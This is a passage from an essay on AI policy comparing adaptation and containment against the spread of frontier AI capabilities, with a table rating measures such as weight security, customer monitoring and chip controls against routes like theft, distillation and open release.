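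Toner's essay is compatible with much of this. She says that her argument covers misuse by people, not AI takeover or the race at the frontier, and that export controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances even if it used the buffers well. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more time to develop defensive technology, and the two disagree mainly about how much time there will be.

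Adaptation and containment are therefore both worth having. Adaptation is the better long-term protection against criminals and terrorists, who will eventually gain any given AI capability. Containment matters more against a rival state during a short period of very fast research, when adaptation would come too late. In the table, "partly" means that a measure slows a route, limits what the recipient can do with the result, or reduces the harm that follows.

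| Measure | Theft of weights | Theft of secrets | Distillation | Independent replication | Open release | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 protection for weights | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Theft alone |
| Staff vetting and compartments | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Theft alone |
| Customer checks and account monitoring | No | No | Partly | No | No | Distillation alone |
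| Hidden reasoning | No | No | Partly | No | No | Distillation alone |
| Shared warnings about attacks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Several routes |
| Keeping the best model in-house | No, makes it more tempting | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for that model | Several routes |
| Chip and remote-computing controls | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | All routes |
| Delaying the publication of weights | No | No | No | No | Partly | Open release alone |
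| Barring Chinese models from sensitive work | No | No | No | No | No | Dependence and hidden behaviour only |
| Adaptation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | All routes, if there is time |
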